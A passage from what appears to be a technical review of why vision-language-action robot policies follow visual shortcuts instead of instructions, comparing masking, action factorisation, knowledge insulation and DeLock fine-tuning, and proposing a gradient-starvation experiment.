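When both inputs become visible again, their contributions add up to 1.18, which is too large, and training lowers the total to 1. The background's contribution changes nine times as fast as the instruction's, so it falls to 0.43 while the instruction's falls only to 0.57. In a crossed case, the network now follows the instruction. Without masking, the background would have contributed 0.9 and the instruction 0.1.

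The calculation assumes the whole cue is hidden at once, but the real method hides scattered pieces of an image. A camera viewpoint or a large background would still be recognisable from the remaining pieces. Masking may therefore work partly by making visual features harder to use, which simplicity bias would also predict.

Lin and colleagues raise a different objection to training on vision first, for goals that depend on both inputs together, as in the block task with changing layouts. In their model, a gate controls the unit that combines the two inputs, and this gate starts open. During vision-only training, the combination can't help predict the action, and an error elsewhere in the model pushes the gate below zero. The gate then passes no signal and receives no useful gradient, so later training with both inputs can't reopen it.

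This shows that permanent damage is possible, but the result depends on a model in which one number controls both the gate and an unrelated part of the output. The robot tests show no sign of such damage. When the robot had to match the colours of blocks according to an instruction, the vision-first policy succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 9 for ordinary pretraining and 13 for random masking.

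### Letting the instruction choose among actions

An earlier method by Xu and colleagues separates movement from instructions more strictly. It uses Bayes' rule to split the policy into two factors:

π(*a* | *o*, *g*) ∝ π(*a* | *o*) × *p*(*g* | *o*, *a*).

The first factor identifies the actions that make sense in the scene, and the second measures how well each one fits the instruction. For grasping, a pretrained model generates many possible grasps from the images alone, and a second model uses the instruction to select one. For movements after the robot makes contact, the method first trains a trajectory generator on images, then freezes most of it and trains new layers that receive the instruction.

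This structure removes some of the competition between routes. The grasp model proposes grasps for several objects without selecting one, so the second model can reduce its error only by learning to choose among them. On the pick-and-place benchmark, the method succeeded in 84% of trials with seen objects and 56% with unseen ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5.

The size of this advantage is uncertain, because *APT*, which several of the same researchers wrote a few months later, reports 84% and 70% for π0.5 on what appears to be the same benchmark. The ablations are more informative. When Xu and colleagues used a single training stage for the part that handles movement after contact, success with unseen containers fell from 60% to 48%, but success with seen objects stayed at 84%. On the LIBERO-PRO Object suite, their method succeeded in only 10% of trials when the instruction named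 a different object. Separating the two factors helps, but it doesn't give the model experience with instructions missing from the training data.

### Protecting what the backbone already knows

The three candidate causes all describe how a network learns from robot data. But a VLA starts robot training with a backbone that can already interpret instructions, and the training can damage that backbone. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, attribute some instruction-following failures to this damage. In one example, π0 ignores an instruction to put a spoon in a bin and picks up a piece of rubbish instead.

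Knowledge insulation lets the action expert read the backbone's activity but stops the action expert's gradient from changing the backbone. The backbone still needs to learn about robots, so it trains on a separate task, predicting the same actions as tokens, and continues to train on ordinary images and text. Policies trained this way followed instructions better than π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. Continuing to train on images and text improved language following even without the gradient block, so blocking the gradient isn't the only way to protect the backbone.

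This fits Zhang and colleagues' attention measurements, in which π0.5, which was trained with a similar approach, could still match names to objects and π0 could not. Yet π0.5 took the shortcut in every crossed trial in Gerigk and colleagues' baseline tests, so the action expert may not use an instruction even when the backbone interprets it correctly. Driess and colleagues suggest that correlations in the training data still sometimes cause their model to ignore instructions.

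In the *APT* comparison, blocking the gradient alone also brought little benefit. Success with unseen objects rose only from 56% to 58%, and success with unseen containers fell from 66% to 40%. However, this version tests only part of Driess and colleagues' method, because it froze the whole backbone and left out the separate action-prediction task they consider essential.

### Keeping a fine-tuned policy steerable

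Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Lock-In*, studied the effects of fine-tuning π0.5 on a small set of demonstrations with very few instructions. A robot that has learned to put bread on a plate may still choose the bread when asked for an apple, which they call concept lock-in. A robot that has learned to use the right-hand cup may ignore a request for the left-hand one, which they call spatial lock-in.

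Their method, DeLock, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the visual encoder's weights close to their pretrained values:

total loss = action loss + λ‖θ − θ_pretrained‖².

At run time, they compute one action for the new instruction and one for the training instruction, and amplify the difference. Counterfactual Action Guidance is similar, but it compares the action for the new instruction with one computed without any instruction. The table combines results from three tasks that test new objects or colours and three that test new positions.

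| Version | New object or colour | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance without the penalty | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Penalty without guidance | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Visual encoder frozen, with guidance | 43 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Penalty and guidance | 55 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

In most of these tasks, the fine-tuning data contain only one instruction, so the policy can fit the data without distinguishing that instruction from any other. But the policy with the penalty still followed most instructions about new objects without any guidance. The solution training reaches can therefore depend on how far the weights move from their pretrained values, even when fitting the data doesn't require using the goal input.

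The penalty didn't have the same effect when instructions referred to positions. One reason may be that the pretrained policy was worse at following these instructions, so there was less ability to preserve. A version of π0.5 trained on the large DROID dataset succeeded in 18 of 20 trials in each of two tasks with new objects, but in only 11 of 20 when asked for the left-hand cup. Huang and colleagues describe it as switching between the cups almost at random. Another reason may be that fine-tuning taught the action expert to favour one location, which a penalty on the visual encoder can't prevent. Guidance helped in this case, but only when the visual encoder had stayed at or near its pretrained state.

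### Which predictions held?

Contrary to the prediction that only the data matter, policies trained on identical, perfectly paired demonstrations had very different shortcut rates when their backbones differed, and strengthening the cue increased those rates. Paired data make it possible for the network to infer its goal from the scene, but its starting state and how easily it can use each input affect whether it does.

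The results for the cue and for task scrubbing support simplicity bias and gradient starvation about equally. Forcing attention onto language didn't distinguish them either, because in π0 it probably failed to make the instruction the easier or faster input to learn from. Vision-first training came closest to distinguishing them, and its results count against the simple claim that whatever a network learns first must starve the rest of gradient. But the successful tests used data in which the images didn't always determine the goal, so they don't show what would happen if the images always did.

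None of these studies measured the gradient on the weights that carry the instruction into the action expert, which is the gradient that matters for gradient starvation. An experiment could record it while a VLA learns to infer the goal from the scene, then compare it with the gradient in a second copy that starts from the same weights and trains on the same tasks with randomised backgrounds. With a flow-matching policy, researchers would have to average the gradient over many examples and noise samples before measuring its size.

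A shrinking gradient alone wouldn't confirm starvation, so the researchers would also need to test both copies on crossed cases throughout training. If starvation is the cause, the copy with the cue should lose its goal gradient while the instruction still has little effect on its actions, and hiding the cue at that point should restore the gradient. If the gradient stayed large and the policy still followed the cue, the cause would have to be something else, such as a backbone that no longer represents the instruction well or an action expert that can't use it.
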